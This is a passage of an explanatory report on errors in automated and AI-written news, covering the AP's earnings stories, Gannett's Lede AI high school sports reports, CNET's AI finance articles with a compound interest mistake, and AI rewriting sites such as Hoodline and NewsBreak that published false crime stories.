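The error count depends heavily on what counts as an error. Patterson told Nieman Reports that the algorithm had caused only two published errors since the project began. The AP had by then published about 10,000 automated stories. At Ferrara's rate of 1%, about a hundred of them would have contained an error, so nearly all the errors would have come from the data and not been counted against the program. The Netflix story was presumably one of those, though the distinction would have mattered little to a reader who sold shares because of it.

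The lower rate also meant more errors in total, because the AP was producing more stories. Seven percent of 300 stories is 21 errors a quarter, while 1% of the 3,700 stories it was producing in mid-2015 is 37. The Columbia Journalism Review guide reports that a web search for corrected Automated Insights stories returned thousands of results, but one correction may appear on many sites, so this isn't a reliable count. Most of the errors were minor, such as the wrong home town for a company or the wrong end date for its quarter.

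### Why a low average can hide a rare failure

Suppose the AP publishes 4,000 stories in a quarter and 40 of them contain an ordinary error, a rate of 1%. Suppose also that the program makes an error whenever a company splits its shares on the day it reports, and that one company does so that quarter. The total rises to 41 errors and the rate to only 1.025%, even though the program fails in every such case.

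The AP's careful start gave less protection than it seemed to. Editors read every story in the summer of 2014, but they could find only the faults that arose that summer. Thousands of correct stories about ordinary results were little evidence that the program could handle a stock split on the same day as an earnings report. Unless somebody thought to make up a test case, the program would first process such a split when a real one occurred.

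An error rate also counts a wrong home town the same as a headline that reports good results as bad. Unusual events tend to attract readers. Companies generally split their shares after a large rise in the price, when many people are already following them. Netflix was the best-performing stock in the S&P 500 index that year, according to Business Insider. The same error in a story about an obscure company might have gone uncorrected for months.

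Automation probably reduced the AP's errors per story, but it also changed the kind of errors. A tired reporter could easily have typed 23.6 for 26.3, but a reporter who followed Netflix would be unlikely to have written that its shares had fallen 71%. The AP kept its editors' attention on 300 particular companies, most of which have routine results in any given quarter. Some of that time would have been better spent on companies that had just done something the template was not designed to handle.

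## The high school sports reports Gannett withdrew in 2023

In August 2023 Gannett, the largest newspaper company in the United States, began running automated reports on high school games in several of its local papers. One of the first, in the Columbus Dispatch in Ohio, printed the names of two template variables in place of the teams' mascots. Gannett paused the project within two weeks. Nobody seems to have found a wrong score in these reports, so they probably did less harm than the AP's Netflix story. But some were so badly written that anyone who read the first sentence would have noticed.

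### How Lede AI writes up a game

Richland Source, a local news site in Mansfield, Ohio, built Lede AI with the help of a contractor. The site had one full-time sports reporter for more than 20 high schools. Its staff wrote hundreds of scenarios for the program, according to Nieman Lab's *Why Richland Source built a system for automating high school sports articles* (2019).

The results come from ScoreStream, a service that lets anyone enter the score of a game. Its users include fans, coaches, parents and students. If two users enter different scores, the more experienced user's score takes priority, and the service blocks troublemakers, according to ScoreStream's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The priority rule can't catch an error when only one person enters a score, as may happen at a small game where a single parent is keeping score.

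Lede AI matches each result to a scenario and fills in the sentences written for that scenario. In one football game, Massillon Washington led Wadsworth 7-0, 24-10 and 27-12 at the end of the first three quarters and won 41-19. The story opened by saying that Massillon "could use an Emily Post tutorial in manners", a reference to the American etiquette writer, and then gave the score quarter by quarter. The program had no information about anyone's manners, so someone had presumably written the line in advance for any team that won by a wide margin.

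Lede AI was a template program, but many people mistook it for a language model in the first year of ChatGPT. Futurism called it generative AI. Kennedy, in *Gannett’s failed attempt to cover school sports with AI raises eyebrows*, guessed that its developers had trained it on text full of clichés. The company's advertising may have added to the confusion. Its website said it used "thousands of human-written variations", and Futurism reported that the system was "trained on" them.

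The difference affects how a publisher can fix the text. Lede AI's co-founder Jay Allred told On the Media that when readers mocked certain phrases, the company removed them from its database. A publisher using a language model can't do this, because the model has no list of sentences to delete from.

### From launch to pause

The Dispatch apparently began using Lede AI on Friday 18 August, according to Awful Announcing (2023). That day it described a football game between two schools in Westerville, Ohio, as a "close encounter of the athletic kind". The next day's soccer report began "The Worthington Christian WINNING_TEAM_MASCOT", and a similar placeholder followed the name of the losing school, Westerville North.

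On Monday 21 August, the Sickos Committee, a sports account on X, pointed out the missing mascots, in a post that Rolling Out (2023) reproduced. Sportswriters and other journalists mocked the football story the same day. The following week, Axios' *Dispatch pauses AI sports writing program* (2023) first reported that Gannett was pausing the project.

Readers noticed the placeholders after about two days, but the Dispatch took much longer to correct them. Awful Announcing found the soccer report still online with its placeholders when it covered the pause, about a week after the first posts. The Dispatch had fixed the report by Wednesday 30 August.

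Allred recalled a launch in "six or seven major markets", but the number may have been slightly higher, since news reports named eight local papers. CNN's *Gannett to pause AI experiment after botched high school sports articles* (2023) found the stories in Columbus, Louisville, Phoenix and Milwaukee and at Florida Today. Awful Announcing added Nashville and Indianapolis, and TheWrap's *Gannett Pauses Use of AI-Written Stories After Brutal Social Media Pushback* added Des Moines. Gannett told CNN that the pause covered every local market using the service. Futurism still found similar stories appearing in some Gannett papers after the announcement, and found that USA Today, the company's national paper, had run some too.

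In a note added to corrected stories, the Dispatch and other Gannett papers attributed the update to "errors in coding, programming or style". They used the same note whatever the error, so readers couldn't tell whether a paper had changed a score or only the wording. Engadget wrote that Gannett had reportedly rechecked every story for factual accuracy after publication.

### Bugs in the code written for Gannett

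Allred said that his company had written custom code for Gannett and that the code "had bugs in it". He blamed these bugs for the unfilled mascot placeholders and for stories that opened with two nearly identical paragraphs.

Engadget reproduces a Tennessee example of the second fault. The first sentence said that the Hardin County Tigers had defeated the Memphis Business Execs 48-12 on Friday, and the next said that Hardin County "scored early and often to roll over Memphis Business 48-12".

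The two faults may be related. The first Hardin County sentence puts a mascot after each school's name, as the opening of the soccer report was meant to do. The second looks like the openings Lede AI supplied to other publishers, which named the schools without mascots. The custom code quite possibly added a new opening for Gannett and sometimes failed to remove the old one. Only the first sentence remains in the corrected story. It is still unclear why the program found the mascots for Hardin County's game but not for Worthington Christian's.

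Lede AI's checking process could not have caught either fault because its checkers read each phrase separately. A phrase with a marked gap for the mascot is normal in a template, and both Hardin County openings were acceptable as individual sentences. The faults appeared only when the program assembled the story, after the checkers had finished their work.

Software could easily have checked the assembled text. One rule could have held back any story containing double square brackets, which never belong in a finished sports report. Another could have held back any story that gave the final score twice in its first two sentences.

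Before Richland Source let the program publish overnight for its own readers, people edited every story for six to eight weeks, much as the AP did in 2014. The code for Gannett was written after that trial, so the trial was little evidence of how well it would work. Allred described no similar trial of the Gannett code. He said the errors came from "a small company working really, really hard to get ready" for a very large customer.

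### Phrases that had been in use for years

"A human being wrote that," Allred said of the line about the close encounter, and he acknowledged that it had been in the program for years. Micah Loewinger, who interviewed him, had found more than 140 Richland Source articles from 2023 with that phrase or a similar one. Fifty of them had "close encounter of the winning kind" in the headline.

The checkers had seen the phrases that readers later mocked and had let them through, and other examples probably passed the same way. According to the Bend Bulletin's *Gannett halts AI-written sports recaps after readers mocked the stories* (2023), a scoreboard "was in hibernation" in one Dispatch story, and a team "avoided the brakes and shifted into victory gear" in another. The Washington Times (2023) reported that the Tennessean in Nashville credited two scoreless offenses with a "Rip Van Winkle imitation".

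A sportswriter might reasonably use any of these phrases once, but the program used them repeatedly, and nobody can see this by reading one story. Futurism found "A suffocating defense" at the start of reports from four publishers in Illinois, Georgia, Pennsylvania and Ohio, none of them owned by Gannett. An editor at any one of them would have had no reason to object to the phrase.

All four games were shutouts, with scores of 4-0, 30-0, 21-0 and 35-0, and one of them was a girls' soccer match. The program had no information about whether the losing team failed to score because of good defense or its own poor attack, so the phrase presented a guess as something a reporter had seen.

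Lede AI promised on its website that its content "never looks the same", but even a large library of phrases cannot prevent repetition. If a program chooses at random among 1,000 openings for one scenario, there is about a 55% chance that at least two of the first 40 stories about it share an opening. Lede AI had thousands of variations, but they had to cover different sports and scenarios, and Richland Source alone was publishing reports on about 10,000 games a year.

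Readers discovered the repetition by typing a phrase into a search engine. Lede AI could have caught it before publication by counting how often each phrase appeared in the stories it generated for all its customers each night. Only Lede AI was in a position to do this, because each publisher could easily see only its own stories.

### Whether anyone at the papers read the stories

In June 2023, Gannett executives promised that the company's papers would not publish AI content without human oversight, according to Harrison Dupré (2023). The Dispatch had its own rule that material from AI "must be verified for accuracy and factuality before used in reporting". Axios emailed Gannett to ask whether its newsrooms had reviewed the game reports before publication, but Gannett did not answer that question.

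Most likely nobody read the reports before they were published. Lede AI advertised that it published stories to its customers' websites automatically, and anyone who opened the soccer report would have seen the first placeholder after three words. Some papers may have checked some stories, but no account of such a check has come out.

The Dispatch's rule was also hard to apply to this kind of story. "Used in reporting" suggests a journalist who consults an AI tool while working on an article, though a reasonable editor would surely have applied the rule to a finished story as well. An editor who read the text would have seen the placeholders but could not have verified the score. The score came from ScoreStream, so someone would have had to check it with a coach or another source. Allred said the editor on duty at Richland Source could call coaches to add to a Lede AI story.

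There was little money to pay for such work. In the 2018 football season, Richland Source published 1,866 automated stories and calculated that they had earned $892.20 in advertising, or about 48 cents each. At $20 an hour, an editor who spent a minute and a half on a story would have cost more than the story earned. Gannett's advertising may have paid better, but any publisher that produces many stories for very small audiences has the same problem.

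Lede AI instead measured accuracy by complaints. Shortly before the Gannett launch, Allred told Poynter (2023) that the stories were about 99.9% accurate by that measure and "probably more like 99.6%" in reality. For 10,000 games a year, that would mean about 40 wrong stories, with readers reporting ten of them. In 2019 the company had claimed more than 20,000 articles without an inaccuracy, but by Allred's later estimate about 80 of them would have been wrong.

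His estimate is more candid than the earlier claim, but it is still a guess. Of the 1,866 football stories in 2018, 700 had fewer than ten page views, so an error in one of those could easily have gone unreported. The company also learned little about its style from complaints about wrong facts, since "close encounter" stayed in use for years.

### The case for covering the extra games

Allred defended the service by saying it gives communities information they would not otherwise have. This is convincing at Richland Source, where reporters covered three games on a typical night and Lede AI wrote briefs on three more, and where the site had added staff since it began using the software. Allred also said readers understood that the briefs were "information, it's not journalism".

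The argument is weaker for Gannett. Axios pointed out that the company had shed nearly half its workforce since a 2019 merger. The 2023 football season was also the first since Gannett closed ThisWeek Community News, a chain of suburban papers around Columbus with award-winning sports coverage. Some of the games that no reporter attended in 2023 might have had a Gannett reporter a few years earlier.

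The briefs also generally left out players' names, which are what local readers most want. An anonymous Gannett sportswriter, quoted by Engadget, said that families look for their children's names and keep the stories as souvenirs. Steven Cavendish, president of Nashville Public Media, thought that publishing nothing would be better than "a box score in word form". That goes too far, because a parent who missed the game may still want the result, but a plain table of scores would have given that parent the same information.

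Allred asked, "What if this had been crime reporting?" He said that similar errors in arrest reports could have done real harm.

### What the two companies did next

Lede AI gave each market its own bank of phrases in autumn 2023 and added a roundup that combines a night's scores in one story, according to Richland Source (2023). Separate banks should make papers in different regions less likely to print the same sentence, though a phrase can still recur within one region. The announcement did not mention any new check on finished stories.

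Allred explained in LION Publishers' *AI adoption* that the company was still selling automated sports results in 2024, along with property transfers and restaurant inspections. A mistake in a story about a restaurant inspection could drive away the restaurant's customers, so checking matters more there than in sports. Richland Source still has a profile page for its automated byline, Auto News Desk.

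Gannett later resumed using AI, with more explicit promises of review. In 2024 it put AI-written "key points" at the top of some USA Today articles, with a notice that a journalist had reviewed them, according to MediaPost's *Gannett Tries AI In Bullet-Point Article Summaries*. In 2025 it advertised for an "AI Sports Editor" and for reporters who would use AI to produce sports stories, and promised "human oversight at every step". Awful Announcing could not determine whether Lede AI still supplied Gannett.

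USA Today Network's *Principles of Ethical Conduct for Newsrooms* now require a person to verify the accuracy of all AI-generated or AI-assisted content before publication. Unlike the Dispatch's 2023 rule, this requirement clearly covers finished stories, but it will still work only if editors have time to follow it.

Gannett, since renamed USA TODAY Co., still has disputes with its staff over its use of AI. In October 2026, unionised journalists at two of its Ohio papers, the Akron Beacon Journal and the Record-Courier, demanded that the company remove their bylines from stories featuring one of its AI tools, according to The NewsGuild's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines over journalistic integrity concerns* (2026).

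## CNET's finance articles of 2022 and 2023, which editors were said to have checked

Between November 2022 and January 2023, the American technology site CNET published 77 short articles on personal finance that its own AI tool had drafted. CNET said that an editor had fact-checked every one. An article on compound interest nevertheless stated that $10,000 deposited at 3% would earn $10,300 in a year, when it would earn $300. CNET then rechecked all 77 articles and corrected 41. Gannett's sports reports were probably published unread, but CNET's editors apparently read these articles and still missed the errors.

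### The trial

Red Ventures, which bought CNET in 2020, also owned financial sites such as Bankrate and CreditCards.com. According to The Verge, the company publishes answers to questions that people type into Google, then collects a commission when readers apply for a credit card or loan. Estimates of the commission on one card range from about $250 to $900. A single commission could have paid for hours of checking at CNET, unlike Richland Source's 48 cents a story.

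According to Gizmodo's *CNET Has Been Quietly Publishing AI-Written Articles for Months*, the first article, "What is a credit card charge-off?", appeared on 11 November 2022. Its byline was "CNET Money Staff", and readers had to hover over or click it to learn that software had produced the text.

CNET later said that editors generated an outline for each article, then expanded and edited the tool's draft. They could choose which domains the tool took its data from and could mix its text with their own, according to The Verge's *CNET pauses publishing AI-written stories after disclosure controversy* (2023). CNET said only that the tool was not ChatGPT, but it was evidently a language model. Journalists elsewhere at CNET couldn't always tell the tool's articles from their colleagues' work, and a former employee told The Verge that the Money writers sometimes wrote like bots too.

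### The compound interest article

Compound interest is interest on earlier interest as well as on the original deposit. If a saver deposits an amount P at a yearly rate r, and the bank adds interest n times a year, the balance after t years is:

balance = P × (1 + r/n)^(n × t)

For $10,000 at 3%, with interest added once a year, the balance after one year is $10,300. To find the interest, the saver has to subtract the deposit:

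interest = $10,300 − $10,000 = $300

CNET's article calculated compound interest earnings with a version of the formula for the total balance, without subtracting the original deposit. "You'll earn $10,300 at the end of the first year," the article said, which is 34 times the true figure. A second example repeated the mistake. The correction, which Vice reproduced in full, puts the earnings in the second example at $304.53, the yield at 3% interest compounded daily.

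The article also said that someone who borrowed $25,000 at 4% to buy a car would pay "a flat $1,000 in interest per year". That would be right only if the borrower repaid none of the $25,000 until the end of the loan. Normally each monthly payment reduces the debt, and the lender charges interest on what remains. Over five years, the term in CNET's correction, the borrower would pay $460.41 a month. The interest would fall from about $916 in the first year to $118 in the fifth and total $2,625, a little over half of the $5,000 that the article implied. Futurism's *CNET's Article-Writing AI Is Already Publishing Very Dumb Errors* (2023) pointed out that the article also obscured a fact useful to borrowers, that paying a loan off faster saves interest.

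Another error concerned certificates of deposit (CDs), which pay interest on money the saver agrees to leave alone for a set period. The article said that a one-year CD compounds only once, at the end, but Futurism easily found one from Chase that compounds daily and another from Capital One that compounds monthly. The mistake would have cost readers little, because on $10,000 at 3% the difference between daily and yearly compounding is $4.53 after one year.

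CNET's staff apparently found one more error themselves while correcting the others. Banks quote savings rates either as an annual percentage rate (APR), which ignores compounding within the year, or as an annual percentage yield (APY), which includes it. The article advised that an account with a slightly lower APR and more frequent compounding might beat one with a slightly higher APY. This mixed two measures, and APY already includes compounding. CNET changed "APY" to "APR", which made the advice correct. For example, an account with a 2.98% APR compounded daily earns $302.47 on $10,000 in a year, while one with a 3% APR compounded once earns $300.

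### Why an editor could miss this

An editor who checked the sums in these examples would have found them correct, because $10,000 plus 3% is $10,300 and 4% of $25,000 is $1,000. The article was wrong about what the numbers meant. In the savings example, it used "earn" where it should have used "have", and an editor who knows the subject may supply the right meaning without noticing the wrong verb. Vice wrote that a distracted teenager could have caught these errors, which may be true of one who knows there is an error to find. Fortune's explainer avoids confusing interest with the balance by giving both figures. It says that $5,000 at 5% earns $250 and leaves a balance of $5,250.

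The sentence just before the car loan example was also roughly right. It said that lenders usually calculate interest on such loans "in simple terms", and most car lenders do charge simple interest, though on the remaining debt. A human writer who didn't understand loans might have been vague here or asked the editor for help, but the tool's draft was worded with equal confidence throughout.

Gizmodo's *CNET Is Reviewing the Accuracy of All Its AI-Written Articles* argued that editors normally assume a writer has tried to get the facts right, but have to question every phrase of an AI draft. Futurism compared CNET's editors to the safety drivers in self-driving cars, who soon lose focus when they have nothing to do. Both comparisons describe automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

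The number of articles is a weak explanation for the errors, though both publications also blamed it. CNET published 77 articles in under ten weeks, fewer than two per working day, though it once published 12 in a day. The reporter who produces most of Quartz handles more than 50 a day. CNET never said how many editors shared the work or what else they had to do, but overload alone seems unlikely to explain why more than half the articles needed corrections.

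Readers were also unlikely to catch the mistakes, because anyone who looks up "What is compound interest?" probably doesn't know the answer.

### From the first report to the audit

In January 2023 the online marketer Gael Breton noticed the disclosure behind the byline, and Futurism reported on the articles. CNET's editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, defended the trial in a statement that *Why CNET is experimenting with AI to write stories* (Roush, 2023) quoted on 13 January. She said every article had been "reviewed, fact-checked and edited by an editor with topical expertise". The articles she highlighted included the compound interest explainer.

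Futurism read the article and sent CNET a list of errors. CNET published its correction on 16 January. If Futurism is right that the article appeared on the same day as the statement, its errors were online for at least three days. Errors in the earliest articles could have been online for about ten weeks.

CNET soon added notices to nearly all the AI articles, saying it was reviewing them for accuracy. By 18 January it had apparently stopped publishing new ones, and on 20 January managers told staff they were pausing the trial "for now". "This will pass," the executive Lindsey Turrentine said of the press coverage.

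The following week, Futurism reported that the tool had also copied from published articles. Futurism found that an article on overdraft fees closely matched an earlier one from Forbes Advisor. According to TheWrap's *Plagiarism Runs Rampant on Many AI-Scribed CNET Articles*, Futurism concluded that the tool changed the word order of existing sentences, swapped words and spliced sentences together. On 25 January, Guglielmo announced the results of CNET's audit.

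### What CNET corrected

Guglielmo wrote that a "small number" of articles needed substantial correction and that several had minor faults, such as incomplete company names, transposed numbers and vague language. In a "handful", whole or partial sentences closely resembled someone else's. CBS News' *CNET's decision to write stories with AI backfires* noted that she gave neither a total nor a count for each kind of problem. The total of 41 comes from the correction notes on CNET's articles, as Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles* reported.

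The 53% figure therefore doesn't measure how many articles misinformed readers, because a vague sentence may mislead nobody and a copied sentence may be accurate. In its note on an article about closing a bank account, for example, CNET said only that it had "replaced phrases that were not entirely original". The Decoder's *CNET sets new guardrails for AI-generated content* (2023) went too far in reporting that editors had found incorrect information in all 41 articles.

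However, "minor" understates the seriousness of transposed numbers in financial advice. A reader choosing a loan could be badly misled if 5.4% became 4.5%. The AP credited its templates with eliminating this kind of error, but a language model can get digits wrong. CNET's editors could also have introduced some of these errors while adding to the drafts.

### Correction rates and error rates

A correction rate is the share of articles that a publisher has corrected, while an error rate is the share that contain errors, found or not. On the evening of 16 January, the compound interest explainer was the only article known to have needed correcting, so the correction rate was about 1%. Nine days later it was 53%, because CNET's editors had gone back and looked for mistakes that were already in the articles.

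Lede AI reported 99.9% accuracy and the AP reported a 1% error rate, but neither published an audit like CNET's to support its figure, so their true error rates could be much higher. The CNET audit doesn't show that their rates were close to 53%, because template programs make different errors and CNET's total included copied phrases.

The audit may have missed errors too, because the team that carried it out, CNET Money, had also approved the articles. When Gizmodo asked whether the same editor would reread each article, CNET did not answer directly. Counting articles rather than errors also gives the compound interest explainer, which had five errors, the same weight as an article with one incomplete company name.

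The audit did not cover CNET's other automated text. A former employee told The Verge that Red Ventures had used Wordsmith, the AP's program for earnings stories, to produce mortgage stories for at least a year and a half. Rae Hodge, a senior editor, wrote in her farewell email that subscribers to a cybersecurity newsletter were receiving unlabelled AI text with errors that "could cause direct harm to readers".

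### Whether the review was real

Every article named an editor, and nobody has produced evidence that any article was published unread, but an editor can read an article without checking it. To find the errors in the compound interest explainer, an editor had to put the car loan into an online calculator and look up the terms of a few CDs, as Futurism did. To find the copied sentences, an editor had to run a plagiarism checker and act on the results.

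CNET admitted that some of this checking had not happened. Guglielmo wrote that in the articles with copied text, either the editor had not used the plagiarism checker properly or the checker had missed the match. The rest of the review probably failed because editors improved the wording and structure but assumed the facts were right. If so, the promise that an editor had "fact-checked" each article described CNET's expectations more accurately than its editors' work.

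Managers may have had reason to insist on more checking. Futurism reported that a person who had attended a Red Ventures meeting about the tool told The Verge that the company knew the tool "plagiarized and hallucinated" before deploying it. This claim rests on one anonymous source, and CNET did not respond to Futurism's questions about it.

### "Humans make mistakes, too"

When Futurism and Vice asked about the errors, CNET replied that it was looking for any others that had got through the editing process, "as humans make mistakes, too". Newspapers written entirely by people do contain plenty of errors. A fair test would have been to audit 77 explainers by human writers in the same way, but CNET reported no such comparison. By its own figures, the AI articles were about 1% of what it published in those months, so it had more than 7,000 other items to choose from.

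The defence might well hold for the minor faults, because a strict reader would find vague sentences and incomplete company names on almost any site. It is much less convincing for the compound interest article, because someone who could write out the formula would be unlikely to believe that a 3% savings account more than doubles your money in a year.

CNET's reply also undermined its earlier promise by pointing out that the human check, which it had offered as the reason to trust the machine's drafts, was fallible. Vice took the reply as an attempt to blame the editor, whom it considered probably the person least at fault.

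### What became of the programme

Red Ventures at first planned to keep using the tool. It improved the tool's plagiarism check and added scores for "quality and AI likeness", according to MediaPost's *CNET Retools Its AI Content Process*. An editor at the company told staff that the likeness scores would help its articles sound human-written and avoid being tagged as AI content. Such scores don't measure whether an article gives the correct interest on a car loan. In late February 2023, managers discussed using the tool again soon, according to The Verge.

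Within days CNET laid off about a tenth of its staff, and Guglielmo left the editor's job to work on machine learning strategy across Red Ventures. Staff writers rewrote the old AI articles, and each now has a note about the rewrite, according to Engadget's *CNET's new guidelines for AI journalism met with union pushback*.

In June 2023 CNET published a policy requiring every item to be "factual, original and edited by a human". The 77 articles had already been edited by a human. CNET (2023) also described a safer use of the tool, a guide to internet providers in Bismarck, North Dakota. The tool took speeds and prices from a database, so the staff writer who checked the draft could compare it with a definite source. When CNET updated the policy in July 2024, it said it was not actively publishing new articles under the tool's byline.

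Wikipedia's editors downgraded CNET as a source because of the AI articles, AleksandarK reported in *CNET Demoted to Untrusted Sources by Wikipedia Editors Due to AI-Generated Content*. Red Ventures, which had paid $500 million for the site, later sold it to the publisher Ziff Davis for $100 million, according to Techdirt's *Dogged By ‘AI’ ClickBait Scandals, CNET (Once Valued At $1.8 Billion)*. CNET also went through several rounds of layoffs in those years and was accused of softening reviews to please advertisers, so the AI articles can explain only part of the fall in price.

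## Local news sites that rewrite other sources: NewsBreak, Hoodline and the sites of 2026

CNET's articles had human editors, but many of the local news sites that have appeared since 2023 credit their stories to reporters who don't exist, and it is often unclear whether anyone reads the text. Their software collects press releases, social media posts and other outlets' stories, and a language model rewrites them. One such site, Hoodline, falsely accused a California county's district attorney (its elected chief prosecutor) of murder. Another wrongly placed a Connecticut school in London. NewsBreak, a popular American news app, carried a story about a fatal shooting that never happened.

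### How the rewriting works

Like the AP's earnings service, a rewriting site starts with a feed, but its feed contains prose instead of figures. It may include police press releases, posts from public offices, charities' web pages and other outlets' articles. The site publishes each rewritten item under a local title. No step requires anyone who knows the town, so a company can add new places quickly.

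Hoodline began in San Francisco in 2014 as a neighbourhood news site with human reporters. Impress3 bought it in 2020. According to Miami New Times, Impress3 had junior journalists use AI and other tools to "reblog police press releases", then moved mainly to AI-generated news as it expanded across the United States. In six days of June 2024, Hoodline published more than 100 stories for Miami alone under four AI bylines.

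NewsBreak carries licensed stories from outlets such as the AP and CNN. It also scrapes the web for local news and press releases and uses AI to rewrite some of them, according to a June 2024 Reuters investigation reprinted by The Standard in Hong Kong. The company said it had more than 50 million monthly users.

A model is more likely to invent details when it has little text to work with. In 2022 NewsBreak used OpenAI's technology to turn publicly visible "snippets" of other outlets' articles into complete stories. If a snippet contains only a headline and a sentence or two, the model has to write something very short or make up the rest. Norman Pearlstine, a former editor of the Los Angeles Times who was advising NewsBreak, discovered that these stories ran under five invented bylines. He warned NewsBreak's chief executive that he could not think of a faster way to destroy the brand. NewsBreak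 told Reuters that the experiment was limited to three counties and ended after ten articles.

Established publishers also use AI to rewrite text, and AI-written passages are now common in American newspapers. Newsquest, a British regional publisher, expanded its team of AI-assisted reporters from seven at the end of 2023 to 36. According to Press Gazette, these reporters use an AI tool to turn press releases into stories and must check the facts and quotes in its output.

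New sites multiplied in 2026. In northern Michigan, a network called Prism News uses AI to rewrite local reporting, according to *Michigan’s newest newsrooms are AI machines built on others’ reporting* (Howard, 2026). *How to fight back against AI-generated local news and pink slime* (Kennedy, 2026) describes a sudden increase in such sites around Boston that autumn. A reporter at The Lexington Observer had counted four AI networks covering the town of Lexington, Massachusetts.

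### The district attorney and the murder charge

In October 2024 Hoodline San Jose reported that San Mateo County's district attorney had been charged with murder. In fact the district attorney's office was prosecuting another man. A judge had just ordered him to stand trial for the alleged murder of a woman whose body investigators had not found.

Hoodline's software was apparently generating a story from a post on X by the office's account, "San Mateo County District Attorney". The post began with the accused man's name. Techdirt's *AI Sludge Local News Site Hoodline Falsely Accuses San Mateo DA* credits a Bluesky user, Nafnlaus, with working out what probably happened next.

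On X, the layout shows that the account name identifies the sender and that the message starts below it. If a program copies both as plain text, that layout is lost and the words "San Mateo County District Attorney" come directly before a man's name. In English, a title in that position normally belongs to the person named. Hoodline's story opened with this combination, followed by the man's age and the charges.

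The AI Incident Database's entry on the case, *Incident 825*, describes the source as a press release rather than a post. The same explanation could still hold, because a press release may have the office's name at the top and the accused man's name in the first line.

The title, the name and the charge all came from the source, so a program that checked only whether each appeared there would not have caught the mistake. A better fix would have been to give the model the sender and the message as separate, labelled items, which would have prevented the same confusion in every later story based on a social media post.

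The easiest fact to check was the district attorney's name, Stephen Wagstaffe. Hoodline could have kept a list of the main officeholders in each county and held any story that gave one of their titles to somebody else. It could also have had an editor review every story that accused a public official of a serious crime. Such stories are rare, so this would have taken little time.

Hoodline also reported that the district attorney's office had helped catch the suspect. If the story was right, the office had investigated its own boss. The Techdirt writer, who lives in San Mateo County, first wondered whether the office had handed the case to another prosecutor to avoid a conflict of interest. The story mentioned no such handover, and on reading further the writer realised that the accused man was not the district attorney.

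### The review that Hoodline claimed

Hoodline said on its disclaimer page that its journalism was "driven by real human insight and discretion" from conception to publication, according to RetailWire. Few readers probably saw the page, which Dallas Observer found through a link at the very bottom of the site.

The bylines were also misleading. Gazetteer SF's *Hoodline using AI to generate news stories and journalist profiles* found that the stories ran under five rotating author names, most or all of them apparently invented. Hoodline publicly confirmed its use of AI after Gazetteer SF asked. By the time CNN investigated, the bylines had a tiny "AI" badge, according to Gold's *A national network of local news sites is publishing AI-written articles*. The Techdirt writer had not looked at the byline and would probably have missed the badge anyway.

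Nobody outside the company knows whether an editor read the murder story before publication. It seems unlikely, because the murder would have been one of the biggest local stories in years, and an editor would have had good reason to make a phone call or look up the name, whether or not they believed the headline.

The volume of stories alone did not make checking impossible. A full-time editor for Hoodline's Miami site in June 2024 would have had up to 24 minutes for each of the week's 100 or so stories, and looking up a district attorney takes less than a minute. But Hoodline would have needed an editor for every city, and its business depended on running a national network without local newsrooms.

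### The shooting in Bridgeton

In December 2023 NewsBreak published a story about a "Christmas Day Tragedy" in Bridgeton, New Jersey, a shooting that never happened. The headline linked it to gun violence in small towns. New Jersey 101.5, a radio station, reported that the story described a local resident dead of multiple gunshot wounds in a home on West Broad Street, a real street, and named the actual county prosecutor's office as the investigating agency.

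The prose was fluent and rather grand. FOX 29's *AI-generated story about deadly Christmas shooting is fake, South Jersey police warn* quotes the opening, about "joyous celebrations" that were "tragically cut short". The story then discussed the national debate over guns. The passages that other outlets quoted don't give the victim's age or explain how the police learned of the death, which a crime reporter would normally try to do.

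The date may have been another clue. Reuters dates the story to Christmas Eve, which would mean it described a killing on Christmas Day before the day had begun. A rule against reporting future events would then have stopped it, as it would have stopped Quakebot's report of an earthquake dated 2025. Niemietz, in *N.J. PD warns residents about AI news article detailing a shooting*, gives the publication date as Monday, Christmas Day, and if that is correct, the rule would not have helped.

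Bridgeton's police department learned of the story because people were sharing it on social media. In a Facebook post on 27 December, the department called the story "entirely false" and said nothing similar had happened in the area in recent memory. NewsBreak told Reuters that it removed the story on 28 December, four days after publication.

A phone call to the police or the prosecutor would have shown that the story was false before publication. NewsBreak instead put a note at the bottom warning that the content "was assisted by AI and may contain errors" and advising readers to verify critical information with trusted sources, though it could have checked a report of a murder in a small town far more easily than they could. Boing Boing's *AI generated article hallucinates Christmas Day murder in small New Jersey town* (2024) reproduces the note.

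### Where the false story came from

NewsBreak told Reuters that the false information "originated from the content source" and provided a link to findplace.xyz, a website whose operators did not answer Reuters' request for comment. New Jersey 101.5 found that the story credited an outlet called New Jersey Insight. That may have been the name findplace.xyz used on the app, but no published account connects the two.

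Kennedy wrote that the report had originated at NewsBreak and appeared to be wholly AI-generated. NewsBreak named a specific source, so its explanation deserves some weight, but the company had an interest in blaming someone else. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1554* (2026) notes that nobody has established which AI models were involved or how much they contributed to the errors. A model may have made up the shooting from a prompt alone, or a person may have invented it and used AI to write it up.

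NewsBreak gave the story a far larger potential audience than an obscure website could. AllSides' *AI Spread 'False' Shooting News About South Jersey Town, Police Warn* (2023) describes the story as appearing on multiple websites, so it had apparently spread further by the time the police responded. Deleting the NewsBreak version did not remove the other copies, and it left no correction for people who had read the story, because the old link led only to an error page.

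NewsBreak also picked up a fake story about violence that Mid Hudson News, in Newburgh, New York, had published through human error. According to Kennedy, the app then added an AI-written commentary lamenting social media's role in violence that had not occurred.

This kind of copying can make a false story look better supported. Someone who searches for a second source will find one and may not notice that both versions come from the same place. A program that checks a claim by counting the sites that report it would make the same mistake, much as ShakeAlert did with its Nevada stations.

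### Wrong times at a food bank

Reuters found at least 40 instances since 2021 in which NewsBreak's use of AI had affected the communities it was meant to serve. The total includes false stories, the ten stories under invented bylines and cases of copying from competitors, so it isn't a count of errors alone. Reuters compiled it from court documents, legal complaints and Pearlstine's memo, and these sources would omit any mistake that nobody complained about in writing.

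Food to Power, a food bank in Colorado, told Reuters that it had to turn people away in January, February and March 2024 because NewsBreak had published the wrong distribution times. The charity emailed NewsBreak's customer support on 30 January and received no reply.

Harvest912, a charity in Erie, Pennsylvania, complained on 12 January about two stories that falsely announced a 24-hour foot-care clinic for homeless people. The charity warned that homeless people would walk to the venue for nothing.

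NewsBreak said it removed all five stories about the two charities when it learned of the errors, and that the stories relied on incorrect information on some of the charities' own web pages. This is plausible, since a small charity may forget to update a page. But the statement does not rule out other sources of error, and Reuters did not report which pages were wrong.

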